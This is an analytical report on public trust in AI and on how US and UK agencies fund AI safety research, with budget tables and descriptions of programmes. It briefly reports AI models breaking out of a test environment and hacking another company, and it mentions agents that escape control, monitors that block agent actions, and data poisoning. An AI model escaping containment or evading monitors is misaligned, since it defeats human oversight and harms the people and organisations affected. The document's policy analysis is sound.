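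In *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026) got similar results from 340 US patients, who judged information labels for a smartwatch that detects an irregular heartbeat. Regulatory approval, high accuracy, a check by the patient's own healthcare provider and evidence of improvement on usual care all made patients more likely to trust and accept the device. Information about how the maker would manage malfunctions had less influence. The researchers compared proactive with reactive auditing, so they didn't test whether an audit is better than none.

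These results are encouraging for funders of testing, because people respond to reliability when someone tells them about it plainly. They are less encouraging about adoption, because every visit in the rash experiment involved AI. The experiment therefore shows which AI system people prefer, but not whether approval would persuade someone who would rather avoid AI. The choices were also hypothetical, and real patients seldom see a line of text comparing a system with a specialist.

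General reassurance seems to increase trust much less. In *Governmental AI projects and perceived trustworthiness*, Kleizen, van Dooren and Verhoest asked whether governments could convince citizens that a particular AI project was trustworthy. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, reports that in Kleizen and colleagues' Belgian experiment, general information about ethical AI had little effect on trust or on support for the policy. People's existing trust in government and AI, and their privacy concerns, predicted their answers better. A press release about a research fund is closer to general information about ethical AI than to FDA approval of a specific device.

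A government's seal of approval on an AI safety test is also likely to reassure more people in countries where trust in the government is higher. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* reports that 81% of people in Singapore trust their own government to regulate AI responsibly, compared with 31% in the United States and a global average of 54%.

### More use without more trust

People have taken up AI quickly without trusting it much. Among UK businesses with at least ten employees, the share using AI almost tripled between late 2023 and June 2026, according to the ONS, the UK's statistics office. DSIT found that 59% of UK adults had used generative AI in the previous three months, while 74% of all adults were concerned that AI might give inaccurate information. *AI adoption insights* (Leaver, 2026) reports that organisations in Australia are also adopting AI while trust lags.

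The growth in adoption so far makes it hard to believe that distrust is among the main things holding AI back, although adoption might have grown even faster if people had trusted AI more. Trust may matter most for uses that have barely begun. Someone who lets a chatbot draft an email may object to a similar system deciding on their benefits. British businesses have also adopted AI widely but not very deeply. The ONS found that the average number of AI technologies per business was about 1.4 in September 2023 and has since risen only to about 1.6.

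The causation may also run the other way, with use of AI leading to trust. Among British workers, 56% of those who hadn't used generative AI in the past year saw it as a risk to society, compared with 26% of those who used it at work every week. Gilbert and Zandermann acknowledge that the relationship is "potentially circular", because people who like AI use it more and people who use it may come to like it. If familiarity explains most of the difference, free training would raise trust more cheaply than alignment research.

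Safety research could even lower trust, at least at first. Much of it consists of finding faults, and people who read that a popular model helped testers with something dangerous have good reason to trust it less. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) makes a related prediction for a survey experiment: people who learn that officials can't fully assess or contest an AI system's decisions will trust government less, even if they also hear about the benefits. A funder that judged its research by public trust would have a reason to withhold findings that lower it.

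Raising everyone's trust in AI would be dangerous, because people can trust it too much. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that users with high trust accept more of a system's wrong advice, while users with low trust reject more of its correct advice. If so, more trust would help the low-trust users and harm the high-trust ones.

### Trust that tracks reliability

A better aim is for people to trust a system when it is reliable and distrust it when it isn't, which researchers call calibrated trust. The UK government's *Public attitudes to data and AI* called for something similar in 2024, "justified trust", a phrase Gilbert and Zandermann also use.

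The difference matters when a funder decides what to measure. Suppose an AI assistant gives 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong, and a user accepts 60 of the right ones and 5 of the wrong ones. An advertising campaign then persuades the user to accept 76 right ones and 19 wrong ones. Uptake rises from 65 to 95, but the user has accepted 14 more mistakes. If the assistant had flagged its doubtful answers instead of being advertised, the user might have accepted 76 right ones and only 2 wrong ones. Uptake would have been lower, at 78, but the user would have been much better off.

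*Engaging with AI* (2025) suggests how to get closer to the second outcome. It compared how much people relied on AI suggestions before and after they received extra help. Seeing how confident the AI was led people to follow it more when it was right and less when it was wrong. Detailed explanations did not immediately change how much people relied on it, although they said they found the explanations helpful. Displaying confidence helps only if the confidence is accurate, meaning that answers marked 90% certain are right about nine times in ten. Public funders could support technical work on keeping it accurate for unfamiliar questions.

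They could also pay for experiments that measure how people act on good and bad advice, instead of how much they say they trust it. Trials of safety labels should include labels that report failures. A label that raises trust when a system passes but has no effect when it fails only promotes the system, and the respondents who disregarded biased training data show that people may ignore a warning they don't understand. This work needs psychologists as well as computer scientists, and much of it is applied. An agency that took the trust argument seriously would therefore fund rather different projects from one that mainly wanted to understand how models work.

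For some kinds of failure, users can't learn from experience how much to trust AI. Someone who uses a chatbot daily will find out roughly how often it gets dates wrong, but not whether it would help a stranger make a weapon or behave differently when nobody was testing it. The public has to rely on whoever examines the models to answer questions like these, so the examiners need to publish failures as readily as passes, even when doing so puts people off using AI.

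## How does the United States fund it?

The United States has no single budget for responsible AI research. Several agencies fund it from larger budgets, each for its own purposes. NSF gives grants to universities in nearly every science. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develops measurement and testing methods, and houses the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI), which tests AI models for the government. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) pays outside teams to work on problems that matter to the armed forces. The published figures for all three mostly cover AI research of every kind, so they provide little more than an upper limit on safety spending.

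### Federal AI research as a whole

The National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), an annual report to Congress, gives the broadest count. For each agency, it lists the cost of programmes devoted to AI and, separately, the AI portion of programmes that are mainly about something else, such as data analysis. The table shows their sum in millions of dollars per fiscal year.

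| Agency | 2024, actual | 2025, estimated | 2026, requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health | 1,270 | 1,265 | 748 |
| NSF | 825 | 890 | 517 |
| Department of Energy, except its nuclear weapons agency | 408 | 560 | 449 |
| Defence, except DARPA | 483 | 531 | 394 |
| DARPA | 322 | 324 | 242 |
| NIST | 52 | 56 | 54 |
| All others | 551 | 566 | 419 |
| Total | 3,911 | 4,191 | 2,823 |

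The National Institutes of Health is the largest funder, but it probably spends much of that money on applying AI to medical data rather than studying AI. NIST, which does the most visible government work on testing AI, accounts for little more than 1% of the total.

The 2026 column shows the president's request, which is about a third below the 2025 estimate. The council published this figure in May 2026, four months after Congress set the budgets of NSF and NIST. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* examined five agencies and found that Congress gave each of them more than the president had requested. The actual total for 2026 is therefore probably well above $2.8 billion.

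Federal spending on AI research is far below what the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended. In 2021 the commission, which Congress had set up to advise on competition in AI, called for doubling non-defence spending on AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in fiscal 2026. Estimated spending for 2025 is about 13% of that, even with defence included. The commission was mainly worried about losing a technological race with China, so the government could have met the target while spending very little of the money on safety.

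### The National Science Foundation

Estimates of NSF's AI spending differ by source. NSF put its fiscal 2024 spending at $636 million. The council's figure for that year is $550 million for programmes devoted to AI, or $825 million including the AI portions of other programmes. The Association of American Universities' *NSF Brief February 2026* (2026) gives a figure of $700 million a year.

Sources differ on whether the president's 2026 request would have raised or cut NSF's AI funding. NSF presented its $655 million request for AI as a 3% increase on 2024, while the council shows NSF's dedicated AI programmes falling by a quarter over the same two years, to $412 million. The two presumably define AI spending differently. On either count, AI would have fared better than NSF as a whole, which the president proposed to cut by 57%. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Science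 Foundation (NSF)* lists AI, quantum information science and NSF's technology directorate as the three activities that the request prioritised.

NSF doesn't report how much of its AI money goes to safety, so outsiders have had to estimate the share from samples of grants. Its plan for fiscal 2026 doesn't separate foundational from applied work either. The plan's first component is "fundamental and translational AI research". Translational research turns findings into something people can use, so the phrase covers everything from a proof about neural networks to a prototype.

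Three NSF efforts have dealt with responsible AI by name:

- Fairness in AI began in 2019 as a partnership with Amazon. Each side pledged $10 million over three years, and Amazon had no say in which university teams won. The programme's third competition closed in August 2021.
- Safe Learning-Enabled Systems began in 2023 with $20 million, part of it from the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and the foundation Good Ventures. It paid for foundational work on guaranteeing the safety of systems that learn from data, such as self-driving cars. NSF awarded $10.9 million in the first round, and applications for the second closed in January 2024.
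- The Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society, which the University of Maryland leads, received $20 million over five years from NSF and NIST in 2023. It brings together computer scientists, social scientists and lawyers, and asks the people whom AI systems affect to take part in designing them.

Only the institute has money scheduled beyond 2026. The three together total $60 million over several years, some of it private, which is about what NSF spends on all AI research in five weeks. NSF also funds work on interpretability and robustness through its general computer science programmes, so this total understates its contribution. But proposals to those programmes compete with every other kind of computer science, whereas a named programme guarantees the subject some money.

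NSF also pays for computing power. Congress provided $30 million in fiscal 2026 for the pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives academics access to computers, data and models. In June 2026 the House science committee voted 29–0 for a bill to put the resource into law, as reported in Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, fears that advanced research will otherwise happen only behind closed doors at large companies. Academics who study the safety of large models also lack computing power, but the resource gives them no priority.

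### Grants that NSF cancelled, delayed or withheld

The amount Congress appropriates for NSF has recently been a poor guide to what the agency pays out. In fiscal 2025 the government cancelled thousands of research grants. FedScoop's *Records show White House, DOGE involvement in National Science Foundation grant terminations* (2026) describes records showing that DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, initiated terminations across NSF and that the White House also flagged awards to cut.

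By April 2026 NSF was making awards more slowly than in 2025, with a shortfall in every directorate, according to APS News' *Science Policy News from AIP* (2026). *US NSF Issues Fewest New Grants in 40 Years* (Wen, 2026), citing an article in Nature, reports that NSF had made 5,684 new awards by 19 August and was on course for about 6,100 by the end of September. That total would be 46% below the average for 2021 to 2024 and the lowest since the early 1980s. The Senate Appropriations Committee had expected the year's money to support nearly 10,000 awards.

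Part of the fall comes from a change in accounting. NSF used to pay for many long grants one year at a time, and staff say it now mostly has to pay the whole cost at the start. With $10 million for new grants, a programme could once start ten five-year projects that each cost $1 million a year, and fund the remaining years from later budgets. Now it can start only two if it pays up front. NSF spends the same amount either way, and grantees no longer depend on next year's budget, but far fewer researchers get grants.

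The bigger cause, according to Wen, was that NSF had moved $1 billion into a central account that its core programmes couldn't use. On 21 September, Quinn's *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds* (2026) reported that the agency was still more than a billion dollars behind on grants with nine days left in the fiscal year. The final amount diverted was $1.4 billion, about a fifth of NSF's main research budget, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds* (2026).

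AI researchers may get some of this money back. An NSF employee told Nature that most of the central account was for a programme of major research challenges in fields such as advanced materials and AI, but nothing suggests that safety would be one of the challenges. Safety researchers who applied to core programmes in 2026 faced the same shortage as biologists.

NSF has also moved money between its directorates. Its research account was the same size in fiscal 2026 as in 2024. Within it, according to Widder (2026), in *IMHO*, the directorate for technology, innovation and partnerships grew by 46%, from $618 million to $901 million, while the six older research directorates lost $860 million, or 16%. All six fell more than 5% below their 2024 levels, although Congress had said that no directorate should.

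Computer science is one of the six directorates, and the technology directorate exists largely to turn research into products. By law, 41% of its 2025 budget went to small businesses. The shift therefore favours applied work and development over foundational research, whatever happens to total AI funding. Widder estimates that the technology directorate received only about a third of what the others lost, and that most of the rest went to cross-agency activities, running costs and polar research.

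The social sciences lost the most, at 40%. By August 2026 their directorate had made only 84 new awards, about 11% of its usual number, mainly in AI, cognitive neuroscience and decision-making. Research on how people use AI could still be funded, since it fits those topics. Sociologists and political scientists who might study AI's effects on institutions have worse prospects, because their fields had received almost no new awards.

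### NIST and US CAISI

The explanatory statement that accompanied the fiscal 2026 appropriation, quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, told NIST to spend "no less than $55,000,000" on its AI research and measurement science. Of NIST's AI money, "up to $10,000,000" was to expand the work through US CAISI. Some websites mistakenly take the $55 million from this statement as US CAISI's budget, but it appears to be NIST's total for AI.

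The first figure is a minimum and the second a maximum, so NIST could give US CAISI less than $10 million without breaking the instruction. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of the House ask for more money for NIST, describes the $10 million as "allocated" rather than as a maximum. NIST's budget officials put US CAISI's funding at $11.0 million in *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). They don't explain the extra million, which may come from elsewhere in NIST.

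The $55 million minimum was little or no increase, since the council had already estimated NIST's AI research at $55.5 million for fiscal 2025. NIST's overall budget rose from $1.16 billion to $1.85 billion, but $663 million of the new total was for local projects that members of Congress had chosen. Funding for NIST's own laboratories fell from $857 million to $844 million.

The president has asked for $28.0 million for US CAISI for fiscal 2027. Gates and Szakal say it would pay for testing commercial AI systems for cybersecurity, chemical and biological threats, analysing leading Chinese models, and assessing how fast AI is progressing. This is applied work, and some of it would be routine testing that the OECD doesn't count as research. Under the request, the centre would also be responsible for speeding up innovation and the worldwide adoption of American AI, so not all of the $28.0 million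 would be for safety. The same request would cut NIST's laboratory programmes by $115 million, so other parts of NIST would lose far more than the centre gained.

A bill from Obernolte would establish US CAISI in law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. It would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032, $120 million in total. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June 2026. Obernolte called the amount "insufficient" and proposed an amendment raising it to $100 million a year, but withdrew the amendment. He conceded that nobody could yet say how much the centre needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also supported a higher figure but wanted to settle it later.

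An authorisation only permits spending, so the bill would not by itself fund the centre. The amount it authorises for 2027 is lower than the president's request. A stable legal footing might matter more than the amount, because at present a new administration can rename the centre or change its mission, as happened in 2025 when the US AI Safety Institute became US CAISI. The draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) includes the centre in a much larger package. Roll Call reports that the package would also override many state AI laws, which makes its passage harder to predict.

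### DARPA's AI Forge

DARPA has funded research on understandable and reliable AI for years. Its Explainable AI programme ran from 2017 to 2021. Assured Autonomy dealt with the safety of machines that learn, and Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception, announced in 2019, developed defences against inputs designed to fool a model. AI Quantified, which followed in 2024, aims to predict mathematically when an AI system will work.

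In June 2026 DARPA and NSF launched AI Forge, with US CAISI as the third partner. DARPA's *AI Forge*, the guide for applicants, sets 15 challenges in three areas:

- **Interpretability.** Researchers are to find which mechanisms inside a model cause a decision, trace why an AI agent took a series of actions, and explain failures that appear only after a long series of interactions.
- **Control.** DARPA defines this as making systems reliably carry out human intent, which is close to what most researchers call alignment. Researchers are to build models that recognise their own uncertainty and ask for help, closed environments that an agent can't escape, and tests that predict how an agent will behave in real use.
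- **Adversarial robustness.** Here the aim is to keep systems working when an enemy has poisoned the training data, taken over one agent in a group, or set another AI to probe for weaknesses thousands of times a second.

Eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies helped choose the challenges at a workshop in January 2026. University-led teams can apply to work on them in "Project Ventures", which DARPA describes as fast-paced research projects. Participating teams will get access to the leading developers' models and computing power, which may be worth as much to them as the grant. The guide does not include a budget. DARPA spent about $324 million on all AI work in fiscal 2025, and the president requested $242 million for 2026.

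DARPA calls the research "foundational", but all of it aims at a practical use. A team that looks for the causes of a model's decisions could be doing what Stokes called use-inspired basic research, as Pasteur did. A team that builds a secure test environment or a benchmark for certifying officials is doing applied research by the OECD's definition. DARPA will revise the challenges every six months, which suits a fast-moving field but could discourage a team from starting a question that needs five years.

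The case for public money here is a version of the spillover argument. DARPA says companies neglect these problems because solving them has no immediate commercial payoff. This is convincing for an agent that must keep information at different levels of secrecy separate, since few private customers need one. It is less convincing for secure test environments, because every developer has had a reason to build better ones since OpenAI's models broke out of one in July 2026 and hacked another company.

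Work on some of the challenges could also make AI more capable. One challenge concerns systems that keep learning from new data after release, and DARPA says their military benefits outweigh the risks. Another is how to judge AI systems that do scientific research better than human experts. A good method would help catch false results, but developers could also use it to train AI systems to do better research. Weapons that reliably do what their operators intend are safer for the operators, but not necessarily for other people.

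### What the strategies prioritise

AI Forge came out of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which called for DARPA to lead a programme on these three subjects with US CAISI and NSF. The previous federal guide to AI research was the Biden administration's National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan of May 2023. The council's 2026 report sets out the current priorities, many of which come directly from the 2023 plan.

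| Strategy in the 2023 plan | Closest priority in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Fundamental and responsible AI research | Next-generation AI research |
| Human–AI collaboration | Human–AI collaboration, to raise productivity |
| Ethical, legal and societal implications | None |
| Safety and security | Security and resilience |
| Shared datasets and test environments | Datasets, test environments and training resources |
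| Standards and benchmarks | Standards, benchmarks and evaluation |
| The AI research workforce | A separate programme area for education |
| Public–private partnerships; international collaboration | Partnerships that make the United States more competitive |

The list no longer includes "responsible" or the strategy on ethics. The word "safety" doesn't appear in the 2026 description of AI research, though the section on robots discusses "physical safety" at length. The Action Plan also directed NIST to remove references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion from its guidance on managing AI risks.

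The wording has changed more than the substance. The council's security and resilience heading includes research on making AI systems interpretable, controllable and steerable, which alignment researchers would recognise as their own work. An applicant who wants to detect deception in a language model can therefore describe the project as security. Fairness research has lost much more, because an applicant who wants to stop a hiring tool from discriminating has no obvious heading to apply under.

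None of these priorities has a specified amount of funding, and the government's larger commitments are to using AI rather than making it safe. In July 2026 it committed $5 billion to using AI for science. Even spread over ten years, that would be $500 million a year, fifty times the most that Congress allowed US CAISI in fiscal 2026. Some of the science might help with safety, for example by improving the detection of new pathogens. But its purpose is to produce discoveries, and if it were counted as responsible AI research, it would far exceed everything else in the total.

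### Where the fiscal 2027 budget stands

Fiscal 2027 began on 1 October 2026, and Congress has not yet passed a full-year budget for NSF or NIST. These are the proposals so far for each agency's total budget, in billions of dollars.

| Agency | 2026, enacted | 2027, president's request | 2027, House committee | 2027, Senate committee draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | 8.75 | 3.96 | 7.0 | 8.83 |
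| NIST | 1.85 | 0.85 | 1.30 | 1.1 |

The NSF figures come from *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* by the Stand Up for Science Foundation, an advocacy group. The NIST figures come from Gates and Szakal, except the Senate draft figure, which comes from *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* by the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans. The NIST totals for 2026 and for the House include local projects.

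The proposals for NSF are almost the same as the previous year's, when Congress settled on a figure close to the Senate committee's, and if the pattern holds it will do so again. The president's request would again favour AI. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) makes AI one of two "frontier initiatives", with quantum information science, while the administration proposes to abolish the directorate for the social sciences.

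Now that $1.4 billion has been withheld, the conditions attached to the money may matter as much as the amount. The Senate committee's draft report rejects abolishing the social science directorate, objects that the administration ignored earlier limits on cuts to directorates, and requires NSF to publish its calls for proposals on time. The House version has few such protections. Congress put similar limits in the 2026 act, but NSF still cut all six older directorates by more than those limits allowed.

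A stopgap law keeps agencies running until 11 December. If Congress doesn't replace it, they will face their third lapse in funding this year (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). On 8 December the House Appropriations Committee released another stopgap, which contains full-year budgets for Congress, military construction and veterans, but not for the science agencies (House Appropriations Committee, 2026, *Committee Releases Bipartisan Measure to Keep Government Open*). The science agencies would continue on temporary funding until 19 March 2027, and Senate leaders are still negotiating a larger package (Rosenberg, 2026, *Johnson Pushes Narrow Funding Plan as Thune Races to Finalize Megabill*).

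A stopgap generally keeps agencies at their existing funding level. If the House plan passes, US CAISI could therefore operate on roughly its 2026 budget for almost half of fiscal 2027 before Congress decides whether to fund the expansion to $28.0 million.

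## How does the United Kingdom fund it?

The AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), is at the centre of the United Kingdom's AI safety funding. It employs its own researchers, tests leading companies' models and runs grant funds for outside researchers. Two other bodies fund related work. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which brings together the country's research councils, mainly funds universities. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) backs projects that may well fail but would matter a lot if they worked.

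British spending is easier to follow than American spending because the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) has published a planned budget for the AI Security Institute (AISI) up to March 2030. But in October 2026 the Treasury complicated the picture by announcing hundreds of millions of pounds for AI security without saying which years the money covers.

### AISI's budget and staff

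AISI began in 2023 as a government taskforce with an initial £100 million. In June 2025 the government's spending review gave it £240 million, which Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported as part of £2 billion for the AI Opportunities Action Plan. That October, DSIT (2025) listed what appears to be the same £240 million in its research plans, as £60 million for each financial year from April 2026 to March 2030.

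DSIT had planned £66 million for 2025/26, so £60 million was a cut of 9%. DSIT described the funding as enough "to maintain current operations". Inflation of 2% a year would take roughly another 6% off its value by 2029/30, so until the October 2026 Budget the government planned to spend slightly less on AISI each year in real terms. These figures are only a guide, because DSIT may move money between years or take it from programmes that underspend.

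AISI is still much better funded than its American counterpart, CAISI. Its planned budget of £60 million is about $80 million at October 2026 exchange rates, roughly seven times the $11.0 million that NIST's budget officials give for CAISI in fiscal 2026. Even the $28.0 million that the president has requested for 2027 would be about a third of AISI's planned budget. The comparison exaggerates the difference a little, because AISI pays for some research that NSF or DARPA would fund in the United States.

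The AI Security Institute (AISI) probably spends most of its budget on its own staff and computing. It has recruited more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to *The Alignment Project*, the website of its largest grant fund. DSIT's plan has a single line for AISI and doesn't separate in-house work from grants, but the fund's first round gives a rough upper limit on the share spent on grants. The round came to about £27 million, of which OpenAI provided £5.6 million. If AISI had paid all the rest in 2025/26, the grants would have taken about a third of its budget. It paid less than that because more than a dozen other organisations also contributed.

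Much of the in-house work is applied. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that AISI tests the most powerful models before companies release them. AISI also develops ways to reduce the risks it finds. DSIT lists AISI's whole budget as research and development, but standard tests don't count as research under the OECD's rules, so the official figure probably overstates how much research AISI does.

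### The Alignment Project

AISI opened the Alignment Project to applications on 30 July 2025, with more than £15 million in funding. Ministers presented it as a way to build public trust in AI. Applicants had six weeks to submit a short expression of interest. According to the UK government's grant notice, *The Alignment Project*, AISI then planned to shortlist applicants within a week and give each shortlisted team four weeks to write a full proposal with help from a "Research Sponsor".

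Using a sponsor is unusual. AISI wanted applicants from fields that had never worked on alignment, and a mathematician new to the subject may not know which problems matter. But a sponsor who has spent a month improving a proposal may find it hard to judge it fairly, so someone else should make the final decision.

In February 2026 the UK government announced grants to 60 projects in eight countries from the fund, which had by then grown to £27 million. AISI had expected to make its decisions in November. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000, which might pay a small university team for two or three years. Winners could also receive cloud computing, and private investors offered venture capital to teams with commercial ideas.

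The money comes from three kinds of funder:

- **Public bodies:** AISI, UKRI, ARIA, Australia's AI Safety Institute, the Canadian AI Safety Institute and the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research.
- **AI and cloud companies:** OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services.
- **Philanthropic and investment groups:** Schmidt Sciences, Renaissance Philanthropy, Halcyon Futures, the Safe AI Fund, Sympatico Ventures and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund.

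OpenAI's £5.6 million was about a fifth of the total. The government did not say how much Microsoft or Anthropic gave. Amazon contributed up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, and the government did not make clear whether the original £15 million included them.

The grant notice sets two priority questions. The first is how to stop an AI system from doing something dangerous even when it is trying to. A team might build a monitor that reads an AI agent's planned actions and blocks suspicious ones, which would be applied research. The second is how to design systems that don't try to do dangerous things. A learning theorist might try to prove what a training method can and can't guarantee, which would be foundational research with a use in view, the kind Stokes associated with Pasteur. A cognitive scientist might study how well people can judge an AI system's answer to a question they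 couldn't answer themselves. That project could be foundational or applied, depending on whether it aims to understand human judgement or to fix a particular training method.

The fund therefore covers more of the range than AISI's testing does. It also pays for research in countries whose taxpayers contributed nothing, and British companies may never use the results. The spillover argument supports this spending, since a method discovered abroad works just as well in Britain, but it may be hard to defend to a Treasury that wants British growth.

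The government said in February that a second round would open in the summer of 2026. AISI now says on its website that it is "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", although it expects to offer other academic grants. The change matters most to people whom the first round attracted to the field, some of whom may have spent the spring preparing applications. AISI may have had good reasons for changing its plans within months, such as wanting to see results before spending more.

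### Should AI companies help pay?

OpenAI and Anthropic help fund the Alignment Project, and AISI tests both companies' models. If AISI hopes for further donations, it has a reason not to embarrass the donors. Researchers who receive the grants may also avoid criticising a company that might fund their next project. A less obvious risk is that company funding could skew the choice of research subjects, even if no one suppresses a finding. Companies may prefer to fund better training methods, which they can use, over studies of whether their safety claims are true.

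OpenAI's contribution is less than a tenth of AISI's planned budget for a single year, so AISI could lose it without laying off any testers. Because the money goes into a pool, researchers don't depend on one company's goodwill. The fund also pays mainly for new methods rather than assessments of particular products, so most of its results are unlikely to embarrass anyone. Without the companies' money, there might be less research.

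Mia Glaese, a vice president of research at OpenAI, explained the company's donation in the February announcement by saying that alignment needs "independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches" and that the fund complements OpenAI's internal work. This is plausible, because outsiders may notice errors that colleagues share. It also means that the company expects to benefit, which helps explain the donation but doesn't remove the worry about which subjects get funded.

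The rules for choosing projects matter more than the amount. Amazon promised half the money for NSF's Fairness in AI programme but had no say in which teams won. In the Alignment Project, AISI tells applicants the outcome, and an expert board advises. The board includes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and a researcher from Google DeepMind, another company whose work the grants might examine. Businesses that apply must accept additional terms, which depend on what the funding partners require. Publishing those terms and who scores the applications would answer much of the objection at almost no cost. The main advantage of a compulsory levy over a donation is that a company could not stop paying if it disliked the arrangement.

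AISI depends on the companies more for access than for cash. It advertises "priority access to top models" to potential recruits on its website, and public money couldn't replace that access if a company withdrew it. Turning down OpenAI's £5.6 million would make AISI look more independent without reducing its dependence on access. It would be much worse for companies to pay for tests of their own models, because they would have a direct interest in a particular result.

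### Research councils and ARIA

UKRI has committed £1.6 billion directly to AI for 2026 to 2030, according to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*. That is about £400 million a year, and nearly seven times AISI's £240 million for the same four years. But the UKRI money covers AI of every kind, and the government's examples of UKRI-backed work include finding faults on railways and analysing brain scans.

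*Budget allocations for UK Research and Innovation* divides UKRI's spending into three categories: curiosity-driven foundational research, strategic priorities, and support for innovative companies. This resembles the split between foundational and applied work, but the categories cover every field UKRI funds, so a large foundational budget need not include any AI safety work.

UKRI's newest AI labs show how hard the categories can be to separate. In June 2026, its engineering and physical sciences council announced £60 million over six years for two labs, as the University of Oxford's *Oxford to host new UK AI Research Lab* (2026) reports. The British Open-ended Learning and Discovery Lab (BOLD), based at Oxford, will receive £30 million, according to Ntumba's *Imperial joins Oxford and UCL in BOLD*. University College London leads the other, the Science of Fundamental AI Research Lab (SOFAIR).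 UKRI has set aside £2 million in each lab for at least ten doctoral students, and Computer Weekly reports that the labs will also get computing power worth tens of millions of pounds.

Both labs do foundational research, but mostly on capabilities. SOFAIR aims to create open-source AI that runs on widely available hardware, and BOLD wants to go beyond today's language models. BOLD also intends its systems to "operate safely and effectively in the real world", according to the University of Oxford's *Professor Anisoara Calinescu and Professor Shimon Whiteson join new UK AI research*. Some of the work will presumably make AI more reliable, but it would be a mistake to count all £60 million as responsible AI research, because developing a system that is meant to be safe is not necessarily safety research.

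Other UKRI money is more clearly connected to responsible AI. In 2023 UKRI announced £31 million for Responsible AI UK, a consortium led by the University of Southampton that brings social scientists and lawyers together with computer scientists. UKRI's engineering council and its innovation agency also helped AISI run the Systemic Safety Grants, which opened in October 2024. The first round had £4 million, with up to £200,000 for each project. "Systemic" refers to the systems that society relies on, such as hospitals, banks and power grids. A project might examine what happens when many banks use similar AI models and all react to bad news in the same way, a problem that testing one model at a time wouldn't reveal.

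The government also founded a separate Laboratory for AI Security Research with around £8 million, according to a forum post by Marsh, to study how AI affects national security. Its research covers attacks that AI makes easier and defences that AI makes possible, so only part of it is about making AI systems themselves safe.

ARIA pays for the most mathematical work. DSIT plans to give the agency £220 million in 2026/27, rising to £400 million in 2029/30, for research in every field. ARIA launched its Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 with £59 million to spend over several years. The programme aims to combine a powerful AI system with a mathematical model of the part of the world where it will act, a precise statement of what counts as safe, and a program that checks proofs. For a power grid, the model would describe how electricity flows, and the safety statement might limit how often any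 area could lose supply. The AI system would have to supply a plan for running the grid and a proof that, according to the model, the plan stays within the limit. Engineers could then rely on the proof without understanding how the AI system found the plan.

The weak point is the model, because a proof about a grid holds only if the model describes the real grid well enough. Nobody knows how to write such a model for a chatbot that talks to millions of people, so the approach is more promising for machinery than for general assistants. Nevertheless, when ARIA joined the Alignment Project, the agency's Nora Ammann said that "mathematically rigorous" assurances would complement ARIA's own programme.

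The programmes cover most of the range from foundational to applied work. Each programme's place in that range is a judgement based on what it mainly funds, since none funds only one kind of research.

| Programme | Money and period | Main kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, including its grants | £60 million a year planned from 2026/27 to 2029/30, before the October 2026 package | Applied research and routine testing |
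| Alignment Project | Over £27 million in one round, some of it private | Foundational and applied alignment research |
| Systemic Safety Grants | £4 million in the first round | Applied research |
| Responsible AI UK | £31 million, announced in 2023 for several years | Mostly applied research |
| BOLD and SOFAIR | £60 million over six years | Foundational research, mostly on capabilities |
| Safeguarded AI | £59 million over several years from 2024 | Foundational mathematics and applied tools |

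Adding up the middle column would not give an accurate total, because some of AISI's £60 million a year pays for grants that appear in other rows, UKRI and ARIA also contribute to the Alignment Project, and the amounts cover different periods.

### The October 2026 package

On 24 October 2026, four days before his first Budget, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, John Healey, announced much larger sums. *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (HM Treasury, 2026) lists them in full. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) reports that on Budget day he added two more security measures, a National Agentic Security Unit and money for cyber security in public services. By then concern had grown about security incidents during tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

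| Measure | Public money | What it pays for | Research or service? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | £120 million, on top of existing plans | Testing, research and technical standards | Both |
| AI Biosecurity Lab | £100 million | AI tools for detecting biological threats and developing vaccines and treatments | Mostly applied research, using AI |
| Other biosecurity measures | £65 million | Biological surveillance and countermeasures for priority pathogens | Service and medical research |
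| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70 million | Finding cyber weaknesses in infrastructure and the wider economy | Service |
| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | Cyber defence by AI agents, including a £25 million fund for British companies | Mostly service, with some development |
| National Agentic Security Unit | £40 million | Monitoring AI agents that escape control, and responding to incidents | Mostly service, with some development |
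| Public-service cyber security | £24 million | Protecting hospitals, schools and local authorities | Service |

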